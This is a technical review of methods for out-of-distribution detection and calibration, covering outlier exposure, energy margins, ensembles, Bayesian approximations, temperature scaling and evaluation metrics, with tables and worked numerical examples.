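*Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a related method, MixOE, which averages training inputs with outliers. This extends training to the region between the data and the outliers, where ordinary outlier exposure has no examples. The paper's own method extends this idea by mixing logits.

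*AOE* (2026) argues that uniform labels systematically shrink the differences between classes, and replaces them with a softened version of the network's own prediction. The target for an outlier is softmax(z/T), where z contains the network's logits and T is a temperature above 1. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the network's own probabilities are 94%, 5% and 2%. With T = 4, the target becomes 54%, 26% and 20%, which lowers the confidence but keeps the order of the classes. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the best finite temperature shrinks the differences less than uniform labels do.

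Softer targets might reduce the harm that Li and colleagues found, since a cartoon of a cat could keep "cat" as its most likely label. But for an input on a low-energy ridge, the target also keeps the wrong class as the most likely label. Repeated softening could still make such a prediction uniform. If training recomputes the target from the current logits at every step, the prediction matches its target only when the logits are equal, so without other influences the differences between logits would keep shrinking.

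### Energy margins

One can also train a network to recognise unfamiliar inputs without changing its class probabilities. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) defines the energy of an input as −log Σ_k exp(z_k), where the z_k are the logits of an ordinary classifier. Adding the same number to every logit changes this energy but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The method adds two penalties to the classification loss, one for familiar inputs with energy above a margin m_in and one for outliers with energy below a higher margin m_out.

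Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal solution has the energy

p(in | x) m_in + (1 − p(in | x)) m_out,

while its class probabilities are those of an ideal ordinary classifier. The network can therefore report separately that an input is unfamiliar and which known class fits it best. Uniform targets combine the two answers in one number.

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the methods by training them with the same architecture and the same outliers, taken from OpenImages. The table gives accuracy and the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The "similar images" come from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 classifiers and from CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 classifiers. For the added-class network, the threshold applies to the highest probability among the original classes.

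| Classifier | Training | Accuracy | Accepted, average | Accepted, similar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.2 | 53.0 | 60.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform targets | 95.1 | 15.2 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy margins | 94.1 | 18.6 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added class | 95.2 | 16.5 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 77.2 | 67.6 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform targets | 77.2 | 35.0 | 84.6 |
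| CIFAR-100 | Energy margins | 73.5 | 35.9 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Added class | 77.6 | 33.3 | 84.5 |

All three ways of using outliers greatly reduced the average error, and the differences between them were comparatively small. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the choice of outliers and the quality of training matter more than the form of the loss. On similar images, none of the methods helped much, and for CIFAR-100 all three were worse than ordinary training. Energy margins also lowered the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy by almost four percentage points, although the ideal solution would have left it unchanged.

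Energy margins avoid the conflict between uniform targets and the exact posterior, but they don't correct a wrong posterior in a gap between modes. The penalties act only on the total energy, so the network could learn to flag the midpoint of class B's modes as unfamiliar and still give B a probability of nearly 1 there. Flagging the input is enough if the system can refuse to answer, but a Bayesian network that multiplies the probabilities into a larger calculation would still carry the error into its result.

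## Ensembles and Bayesian averaging between clusters of data

Unlike uniform-posterior training, an ensemble doesn't need training inputs away from the data. An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data, and its prediction is the average of their class probabilities. If the members agree near the data and disagree elsewhere, the average is confident only near the data. Bayesian methods also average predictions, but over a probability distribution on the weights of a single network. In both cases, the benefit depends on whether the averaged predictions differ in the gaps between clusters.

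### What averaging can change

An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, and it equals that average whenever all members rank the same class first. Averaging therefore lowers confidence only where members predict different classes. For example, if two members both assign class A a probability of 90%, the average is also 90%, but if one assigns it 90% and the other 10%, the average is 50%.

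The mixture density networks that Park and Matsumoto tested at the midpoint are a good example because the four runs made different errors. The paper doesn't average the runs, so the last row of the table is this report's own calculation from the published, rounded probabilities.

| Run | Single-mode class | Bimodal class | Other single-mode class | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 9.65 |
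| Seed 43 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| Seed 44 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 8.62 |
| Seed 45 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 8.82 |
| Average of the four | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | about 0.46 |

Averaging the runs lowers confidence from a mean of 84% to 50%, and divergence from a mean of 7.03 to about 0.46. The drop in divergence depends on the one run that gave the bimodal class 16%. Without that run, the average would give this class almost no probability. Assuming the numerical floor of 10⁻¹² that the published figures imply, the divergence would then be about 8.6, barely below the mean of 9.0 for the other three runs individually. Confidence would still fall to about 61%.

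Averaging the four networks' log densities before applying Bayes' rule would leave the divergence at about 6.1. Averaging logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so a single network that gives a class almost zero probability can rule it out for the whole ensemble.

Averaging the four runs of Park and Matsumoto's unregularised energy model does not change the result, because each run gave the bimodal class a probability of practically 1. The runs' energies may have differed greatly. If four members made the bimodal class's energy too low by 10, 20, 40 and 80 units, each would still give that class a probability above 99.98%. A user could notice such a disagreement by comparing the energies, but not from the averaged probabilities.

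### Why separately trained networks disagree

The members of a deep ensemble usually have the same architecture but differ in their random initial weights and the order of their training examples. Many settings of the weights fit the same data almost equally well, and each training run ends at a different one. The loss forces the resulting functions to agree where there is data, but elsewhere they can keep differences that come from their initial weights.

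Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained 100 networks with different seeds on two inputs, 0 and 1, each with its own label. All the networks learned both labels, but their predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 varied widely from network to network. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made the predictions much more alike across the whole interval.

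The noise gives the networks training examples in the gap. In a batch of 1,024 examples, it would typically move one or two more than 0.3 toward the other class. The exact posterior for the noisy problem is also sharp, with even odds at 0.5 and 99.3% for one class at 0.55. Agreement between the members is appropriate here because they learned it from data. But we can't tell from agreement alone whether it came from data or from a bias that all the networks share. The energy models agreed at the midpoint without any training examples near it, probably because they had the same smooth architecture and loss.

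The theorem of Hein and colleagues implies that, far outside the data, each ReLU network in a deep ensemble approaches 100% confidence in some class along almost every ray. The ensemble averages its members' predictions, so its confidence approaches the fraction of members that predict the most common class. With five members, that limit is 60% if three predict class A and two predict class B, and 100% if all five predict A. The members are likely to agree in many directions because they all learned from the same examples which class lies on which side.

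### Independent weights and the gap between clusters

Bayesian neural networks derive the disagreement from probability theory. One starts with a prior distribution over the weights and uses Bayes' rule to obtain a weight-space posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. The prediction is the average over this distribution. Exact calculation is impossible for all but trivial networks, so people use approximations:

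- Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own independent Gaussian and adjusts these Gaussians to match the weight-space posterior as closely as possible.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off hidden units at random, both in training and in use, and averages the resulting predictions.
- The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the weights found by ordinary training and takes its covariance from the curvature of the training objective.
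- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the weight-space posterior itself. It is slow, and researchers use it as a reference for small networks.

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that the mean-field method can miss the uncertainty between two clusters of data. They fitted networks with one hidden layer of 50 units to noisy points from a sine wave, leaving a gap in the middle. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a linearised Laplace approximation gave narrow error bars at the data and wider ones in the gap. The mean-field error bars were about as narrow in the gap as at the data.

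The reason is that uncertainty confined to a gap requires the weights to vary together. Suppose there are clusters of data at −1 and 1, and a network computes

f(x) = w₁ max(0, x + 1) + w₂ max(0, x) + w₃ max(0, x − 1).

If the weights are always in the proportions 1, −2 and 1, with a random overall size t of variance 1, the function is tent-shaped. Its value is 0 at both clusters and t at the midpoint, so all the uncertainty lies in the gap. If the weights are instead independent, each with the same variance as before, the variance of the function is still 1 at the midpoint but 8 at the right-hand cluster, because changes in w₁ no longer cancel changes in w₂. Training would have to shrink this variance to fit the data there, and the uncertainty in the gap would shrink with it.

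A longer paper by Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, turns this into two theorems about fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For Monte Carlo dropout that leaves the inputs intact, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input. On any line segment, it therefore can't exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. The proof is short. With the first layer fixed and the output weights independent, the variance is

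Var[f(x)] = Σ_i Var[w_i] max(0, a_i(x))² + Var[b],

where a_i(x) is the input to hidden unit i and b is the output bias. Each a_i is linear in x apart from a constant, so each squared term is convex, and so is their sum. Correlations between weights would add negative terms and break the convexity.

For mean-field Gaussians on all the weights, the result is slightly weaker. The variance at a point r between p and q is at most the sum of the variances at p and q in two cases. In the first, the segment from p to q passes through the origin, and r is nearer the origin than p and q are. In the second, the segment is parallel to a coordinate axis and crosses the plane where that coordinate is zero, and r is nearer that plane than p and q are.

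The four-cluster example meets both conditions. The segment between class B's modes passes through the origin, and the segment from A's centre at (2, 2) to B's mode at (2, −2) is parallel to one axis and crosses the other at (2, 0). A mean-field network with one hidden layer and small logit variances at the cluster centres must therefore also have small logit variances at both kinds of midpoint. The bound applies to every distribution of this form, so changing the prior, regulariser or optimiser cannot remove it.

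Foong and colleagues also checked that the approximation causes the overconfidence between clusters. For a network with 50 hidden units and data in two clusters in the plane, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave almost the same predictions as a Gaussian process that represents an infinitely wide Bayesian network. Both were much less certain between the clusters than at them, while the mean-field method and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at the data.

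### Tests with the middle removed

Ordinary test sets rarely reveal this problem. In the earlier of the two papers, Foong and colleagues sorted standard regression datasets by one input variable at a time, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. On ordinary random splits, the mean-field method and linearised Laplace were the best of the methods tested. On the middle-third splits of two datasets, "energy" and "naval", ordinary training and the mean-field method both failed badly. The average test log likelihood of ordinary training was dozens or hundreds of natural-log units below that of linearised Laplace. Only linearised Laplace did well on random splits and avoided such failures. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of weights, so in this form it suits only small networks.

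The later paper, by Foong and colleagues, tested how well such uncertainty guides active learning on the naval dataset, which has 14 input variables and 11,934 points in clusters. They started each model with five labelled points and added 50 more one at a time, each time choosing the point where the model's prediction was most uncertain. The table gives the root-mean-square test error after this process and after choosing points at random. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

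| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen / random | Mean-field, chosen / random | Dropout, chosen / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.69 / 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.36 / 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 / 0.15 | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 / 0.16 | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

Choosing points by uncertainty instead of at random made the mean-field network with one hidden layer six times worse. The network repeatedly selected points from the outer clusters and never from those nearest the centre, as one would expect if its uncertainty near the centre was too low. The same procedure reduced the Gaussian process's error by about a factor of three.

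Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues that active learning is a poor test of approximate inference because it introduces its own biases. The Gaussian process result weakens this objection, since the Gaussian process used the same selection procedure and benefited from it. But a Gaussian process is a different model from a network with 50 units per layer, so the approximation may not explain all of the difference in their results.

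### Whether depth removes the limit

The two theorems don't extend to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, both approximations can match any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function as closely as desired on a bounded region. For the mean-field case, the construction uses two units in the second hidden layer, one to compute the desired mean and the other to compute the desired standard deviation. The second unit's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so the network's output has the desired variance at every input.

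Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) develop this possibility further in *Liberty or Depth*. They prove that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently wide mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate the whole predictive distribution, not only its mean and variance. They also show how independent weights can act like correlated ones. In a network without nonlinearities, the weight matrices multiply into a single matrix, and with three or more layers any two entries of that matrix can be correlated. Depth therefore provides some of the coordination that the tent function needs.

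Both groups accept that a good solution exists in deeper networks, but they disagree about whether training finds it. Foong and colleagues compared networks of increasing depth with the Gaussian process at 300 points along a line through two clusters. Between the clusters, the standard deviations of the mean-field method and dropout were often about ten times too small, and greater depth did not help. When they started training from weights that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed that uncertainty. This is strong evidence that the variational objective itself is partly responsible, because the optimiser moved away from an available solution.

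Farquhar and colleagues object that these experiments used small networks and little data, with at most 16 input variables and 55 training points. They also point out that the theorem for one hidden layer weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. Away from the special line segments, the bound on the variance at a point is a sum over the corners of a surrounding box. With ten inputs the box has 1,024 corners, so the bound allows the variance inside to be about a thousand times the average at the corners. The theorem also bounds only the variance of each logit, which doesn't directly limit how uncertain the choice of class can be.

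Their own evidence on gaps is thin. A mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 units, trained on 1,500 points in two groups, became less certain between the groups, though not as much as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did. This result came from a single training run, after they had tried a range of settings for the balance between the prior and the data. It shows that a deep mean-field network can be uncertain in a gap, but not that one usually will be.

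Most of their other experiments do not test uncertainty between clusters. In networks of about 1,000 weights, they fitted Gaussians to samples from the weight-space posterior and found that ignoring correlations did much less harm in deeper networks. But they started every sampling run at a mean-field solution and examined one peak of the distribution, which favours regions where the mean-field approximation works. For large image classifiers, they report similar performance with and without correlations. Accuracy was similar, but SWAG's calibration error on ImageNet with a ResNet-152 was 0.057 without correlations and 0.028 with them. For another pair of methods, the error was lower without correlations (0.029) than with them (0.080), though the two methods also differed in other ways. These comparisons used ordinary test images, which provide little evidence about the gaps between clusters.

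The mean-field method and dropout therefore remain doubtful choices, even in deep networks, for users who care about predictions in the gaps between clusters of data. Users who need only good average performance on familiar inputs have less reason to avoid them.

### A Gaussian on the last layer

Far from the data, a much cheaper Bayesian treatment gives a provable benefit. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep all the layers of a trained two-class network except the last as they are, and put a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ on the weights of the last. If φ is the vector of features for an input, the logit then has mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ. Averaging the class probability over this distribution gives approximately

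P(class 1 | x) ≈ sigmoid(μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

As the input moves away along a ray, the features of a ReLU network eventually grow linearly. The mean logit grows linearly too, but so does the square root in the denominator, and the ratio levels off. The mean is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖ in size, and the variance is at least λ_min‖φ‖², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. In the limit, confidence is therefore at most

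sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min)).

An ordinary ReLU network has no such limit on its confidence. The Gaussian also does not move this approximation's decision boundary, so the method does not reduce accuracy and works on a network that has already been trained.

The bound can be too high to be useful. If ‖μ‖ is 2, it is 58% for λ_min = 100, 96% for λ_min = 1 and practically 100% for λ_min = 0.01. More data usually reduces uncertainty about the weights and makes the eigenvalues smaller, so the guarantee tends to weaken as the network improves. A wider prior lowers confidence far from the data, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that it also makes the network underconfident on inputs similar to the training data.

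Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, remove the ceiling problem by making the variance grow faster. The variance of a network with finitely many ReLU features grows as the square of the distance. The extension adds a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many ReLU features, placed at ever greater distances from the origin. In one dimension, its variance at x is σ²|x|³/3, where σ² is a chosen scale. This cubic term eventually outweighs the linear growth of the logit, so the class probabilities approach 1/K in every direction, for any number of classes K.

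Confidence approaches 1/K gradually. If a two-class network's logit equals the distance x, σ² is 1, and we ignore the network's own variance, confidence is about 70% at a distance of 10, 57% at 100 and 52% at 1,000. The original network would be almost certain at all three distances.

We can conclude little about gaps from either result. The added process has zero variance at the origin by design, to avoid disturbing predictions on the data, which is assumed to lie near there. In the four-cluster example, the midpoint of B's modes is the origin, so the extension would add nothing there. Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the process to the network's internal features, which lets it adapt to the data, but its effect in a gap then depends on those features.

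The last-layer Gaussian can in principle be uncertain in a gap. Foong and colleagues found higher uncertainty between two clusters when they fixed the first layer and gave the output weights a Gaussian with full covariance. But the variance φᵀΣφ depends on the input only through its features φ. If an encoder keeps only the sum x₁ + x₂, as in the earlier example of feature collapse, the midpoint has the same features as the modes of B, and therefore the same variance.

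The formula also gives the variance needed to reduce confidence in a wrong prediction. If the mean logit at a midpoint is 5, confidence without averaging is 99.3%. A variance of 1 lowers this only to 98.6%, and lowering it to 60% would take a variance of about 385, or a standard deviation of nearly 20. Even infinite variance would only make the two classes equally probable, because a Gaussian centered on the wrong mean never makes the correct class more probable.

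### An ensemble built from one network

Training many networks takes a lot of compute. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) instead builds an ensemble from a single trained network. For each member, the method adds random changes to the weights of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer by least squares so that its output on a sample of familiar inputs stays as close as possible to the original. The members therefore agree on familiar data but may disagree on inputs where the correction does not generalize.

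Quint derives an exact formula for what remains after the correction. Let Δ(x) be the change that the perturbation causes in the hidden representation of an input x. The least-squares fit in effect predicts this change from the changes at the familiar inputs x_i, with weights α_i(x), and the remaining change in the next layer's output is

Θ[Δ(x) − Σ_i α_i(x) Δ(x_i)],

where Θ contains the original weights and bias of the corrected layer. Disagreement thus appears only where familiar inputs fail to predict the effect of the perturbation. In simulated robots, it generally rose with distance from the familiar representations, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.75 in two environments.

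The table gives results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. "Near" means images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and "far" means digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The deep ensemble had five members.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Area under the ROC curve, near (%) | Area under the ROC curve, far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 95.8 | 89.0 | 93.0 |
| SWAG | 95.4 | 90.0 | 94.2 |
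| Deep ensemble | 96.6 | 91.1 | 94.6 |
| Perturb and Correct | 95.6 | 91.6 | 95.1 |

Perturb and Correct was slightly better than the deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images but about one percentage point less accurate. The methods differ more in training time. Training the original network for Perturb and Correct took 8,010 seconds, and building an ensemble from it added at most about 100, whereas training 50 separate networks would take roughly 400,500 seconds. The two methods are about equally slow in use, since both evaluate every member.

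The correction is important for these results. On ImageNet, with a transformer of 86.6 million weights, correcting the perturbations raised the area from 72.5% to 76.5% for near images and from 84.4% to 87.9% for far images. A simple detector based on the distance between an input's features and those of the training data did better than both versions, at 78.8% for near images and 92.6% for far images.

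Quint also reports a clear failure in a study with 27 seeds. The method predicted the movements of simulated robots, and its uncertainty had to distinguish familiar behaviour from random actions. The area under the curve was at least 0.98 for three robots but 0.343 for a humanoid, well below chance. Quint states that an unfamiliar input need not cause disagreement.

The formula suggests that a gap between modes may be one such case. Suppose that no ReLU switches on or off along the line between two modes, before or after the perturbation. The hidden representation at the midpoint is then exactly the average of those at the modes, and any corrected layer that gives the right output at both modes also gives the original output at the midpoint. All the members would agree there and repeat any error the original network made. The smoothness that probably causes a low-energy ridge between modes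 would then also prevent the ensemble from detecting it. Quint didn't test midpoints, so how often this happens in trained networks is unknown.

### When an optimiser searches for the errors

Errors are harder to prevent by averaging when an optimisation process selects for inputs on which the members are wrong, as happens in the training of language models. A reward model is a network that learns from human judgements to score a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Some of those answers will be unlike any in the reward model's training data and will score highly only by mistake. Averaging the scores of several reward models can make such mistakes rarer.

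A simple calculation shows what this can achieve. Suppose that many answers are equally good, that each reward model's score for an answer has a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1, and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The average of M models then has an error with standard deviation

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

The table gives the expected error in the score of the winning answer when an optimiser picks the highest-scoring one.

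| Reward models | Correlation of errors | Best of 1,000 answers | Best of 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

Averaging four models with independent errors halves the overestimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models remove only about a fifth of it, and even an unlimited number would remove only about 30%. A longer search can more than cancel this gain, since the best of a million answers under four correlated models is overestimated by more than the best of a thousand under one.

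Using the lowest score in the ensemble instead of the average protects better against an answer that only one model overrates. It gives no protection against an answer that all of them overrate, for instance because they were all trained on human judgements that favoured long answers. This resembles the energy models' error at the midpoint, where all four runs predicted the same class. But here the optimiser moves towards the error, while a draw from the data would almost never land on it.

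## Recalibration, and how the methods compare under distribution shift

Recalibration takes less computation than an ensemble because it adjusts the probabilities of a trained classifier without training another network. The most common form, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a temperature T, chosen to minimise the average negative log probability of the correct labels on held-out examples.

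### One number fitted on held-out data

Suppose the two logits of a two-class network differ by 3 on each of 1,000 held-out inputs. Its confidence is then always 95%, but it classifies only 800 of them correctly. The best temperature lowers the confidence to 80%, which requires 3/T = log 4, or T = 2.16. The average loss falls from 0.65 to 0.50. The network still makes the same 200 mistakes, because dividing both logits by a positive number can't change which one is larger.

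Suppose a new camera produces blurred images. The logits still differ by 3, but the network is right only 60% of the time. The best temperature for these images is 7.4, but nothing in the held-out set indicates this. With T = 2.16, the network is still 80% confident, 20 percentage points too high. Far from the data, as shown earlier, no fixed temperature stops a ReLU network's confidence from approaching 100%.

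In the four-cluster example, fitting a temperature could even make the midpoint worse. The clusters are so well separated that a good classifier labels every example in an ordinary held-out sample correctly, and the loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero. If B's energy at the origin is 1 unit too low, B gets a probability of 58% there at T = 1 and 99.99% at T = 0.1. Lowering T reduces the loss so little that an optimiser might leave T near 1, but raising T would increase the loss.

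### When one temperature is enough

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, works out the best temperature exactly for a simple case. Graph neural networks classify linked items, such as accounts in a social network, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. Bahi assumes two equally common classes whose features are Gaussian, with centres at −r and r and standard deviation σ. A share h of the links joins items of the same class. For an item of the positive class with d neighbours, the average of the neighbours' features has mean (2h − 1)r and variance

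(4h(1 − h)r² + σ²)/d.

If the network is calibrated on the original graph, a logit of t gives a confidence of sigmoid(t). On a changed graph, the accuracy at that logit is sigmoid(κt), so the best temperature is 1/κ. For Gaussian classes, Bayes' rule makes κ equal to the ratio of mean to variance on the new graph, divided by the same ratio on the old one. With r = σ = 1 and the same number of neighbours, if h falls from 0.9 to 0.7, κ is 0.37 and the best temperature is 2.7. Predictions with 95% confidence would be right only about 75% of the time. At h = 0.5, κ is zero and no finite temperature is high enough. When h is below 0.5, the predictions are wrong more often than right, and no temperature can fix that.

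Bahi also proves that a single temperature is optimal when the shift affects all items alike. Overconfidence between modes doesn't meet this condition, because a model can be right at the modes and need correction only between them.

Bahi shows that when a single temperature is enough to restore calibration, finding it requires only the accuracy on the new graph. Bahi's method, STAC, estimates this accuracy without labels. It halved the calibration gap on artificial shifts but was unreliable on five real graphs. A temperature fitted with the true labels restored calibration on all five, so the problem was STAC's estimate of the accuracy rather than the use of a single temperature.

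### Recalibrating with other inputs

Fitting a recalibration method partly on unfamiliar inputs can prepare it for an unknown shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested this on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new camera locations. They added about one photograph of a texture for every ten held-out examples and labelled it with probability 1/K for each of the K classes. This improved calibration under shift for all the recalibration methods they tried. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based calibration, which was designed for shifted data and sets a separate temperature for each input.

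In the numerical example, if we add 100 textures on which the two logits also differ by 3, the best temperature rises from 2.16 to 2.45 and confidence falls from 80% to 77%. The error on blurred images shrinks from 20 points to about 17, but the network becomes about 3 points underconfident on familiar images. Uniform labels always push the fitted temperature up, so this method lowers confidence on all inputs, familiar or not. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on ordinary test images.

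Density-aware calibration sets a separate temperature for each input, based on the distance between its features and those of the nearest known examples. Roschewitz and colleagues report that it improved calibration substantially on mammograms, had little effect on many other datasets, and worsened calibration under shift for some combinations on tissue images. A method based on feature distances also can't correct the confidence on an unfamiliar input whose features have collapsed onto familiar ones.

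If unlabelled inputs from the new distribution are available, one can weight each held-out example by how much more common inputs like it are in that distribution. The weights become unstable when the two distributions differ greatly. The method fails completely at the midpoint of the four clusters, because an ordinary held-out set contains no examples near the origin to upweight.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, show that matching the whole input distribution is unnecessary. They assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the true posterior at each input stays the same. Under this assumption, they prove that a model's calibration carries over to the new distribution exactly when the average true posterior among inputs that receive the same predicted probabilities is the same in both distributions.

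In their example, inputs follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 whose mean moves from −0.5 to 0.5. The model gives class 1 a probability of 1 − 0.25x², while the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. At both x = −1 and x = 1, the model's probability is 75% and the true probability is 50%. The shift makes x = 1 more common and x = −1 less common, but the error stays at 25 percentage points at both. The condition preserves the model's existing calibration, whether good or bad.

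The loss turns this condition into a training penalty. It groups inputs by predicted probability and compares the average posterior of the old and new inputs in each group. The true posterior is unknown, so Dong and colleagues estimate it with a second output layer trained on the labelled old data. The table gives the expected calibration error, in percent, for networks trained on two collections of handwritten digits and tested on house numbers. The last column gives the error when calibration uses the correct labels of the house numbers.

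| Network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Distributionally robust learning | Expectation consistency loss | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 23.7 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-20 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 40.1 | 36.8 | 0.5 |
| DenseNet-40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 42.0 | 38.4 | 0.9 |

The new loss removed about half or more of the error, while temperature scaling removed almost none. But its error was only 2 to 4 percentage points lower than that of distributionally robust learning, an earlier method, and this difference is roughly one standard deviation of the results across ten runs. The remaining error of 21% to 38% is still large, and the second output layer is a likely reason. It uses the same features as the original classifier and also has no labels from the new distribution, so both could give the same wrong answer in a gap between modes. The method also needs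 inputs from the new distribution during training, so it can't be used for an unforeseen shift.

A small labelled sample from the new distribution allows a stronger guarantee through conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a probability. With 99 labelled examples and a target of 90%, the method scores how badly the model's output fits each correct label and takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new input, it returns every label that scores no higher than the threshold. The set then contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, point out that this average can be a weak guarantee, because a model that has memorised 90% of the population can reach the target with sets that miss the correct label for the other 10%. They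 train a second model to predict where the first one is wrong, and use its output to enlarge the sets there. This requires no assumption about the kind of shift, but the second model, like the first, learns only where it has labelled examples.

### What each measure misses

Researchers compare these methods with several measures, each of which ignores something that matters.

- The expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether the model is more confident when it is right. Researchers estimate it by grouping predictions by confidence, and the result depends on how they choose the groups.
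- Log loss, or cross-entropy, is lowest on average for a model that reports the true probabilities, but a few confident mistakes can dominate it. An input from a new class has no correct label, so log loss doesn't apply there.
- Mean maximum confidence is the average confidence over a set of inputs. It needs no labels, but a low value is only desirable if the model has no good grounds for an answer.
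- AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random familiar input gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the confidences.
- The rate of false positives at 95% recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. It depends heavily on the least confident familiar inputs.
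- Midpoint KL compares the model with the exact posterior at a single point. It requires a known distribution and doesn't cover the surrounding area.

Four imaginary models show how far these measures can disagree. Each has three classes, classifies 90% of familiar inputs correctly, and gives its first choice some probability, then divides the rest equally between the other two classes. Model 1 is 90% confident on every input, familiar or not. Model 2 is 99.9% confident on familiar inputs and 99% on unfamiliar ones. Model 3 is 90% confident on familiar inputs and gives uniform predictions on unfamiliar ones. Model 4 is 99% confident on four fifths of familiar inputs and 54% on the rest, with accuracy matching its confidence in both groups, and 90% confident on unfamiliar inputs. All four treat the midpoint like any other unfamiliar input.

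| Model | ECE | Log loss | Mean confidence, unfamiliar | AUROC | False positives at 95% recall | Midpoint KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.39 | 90% | 0.5 | 100% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 99% | 1.0 | 0% | 2.44 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.39 | 33% | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 90% | 0.8 | 100% | 0.93 |

Model 2 detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly, but its confidence is close to 1 on all of them, so its probabilities would mislead anyone who used them without the right threshold. Model 4 has a respectable AUROC, but a threshold low enough to accept 95% of familiar inputs includes those with 54% confidence, and it also accepts every unfamiliar input. Model 3 looks best overall, but if a ridge made it confident at the midpoint alone, only the last column would change.

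AUROC and the false positive rate also don't account for how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and only 5% of unfamiliar ones, and one input in a thousand is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct.

### Increasing corruption, in 2019 and 2026

The standard historical comparison is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They corrupted test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. They also tested a model that predicts ad clicks, replacing growing shares of its categorical inputs with random values. Each ensemble had ten networks. The table gives the median ECE over the corrupted test sets, with the upper quartile after the slash.

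| Data | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.037 / 0.110 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.032 / 0.053 |
| Ad clicks | 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.085 / 0.116 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

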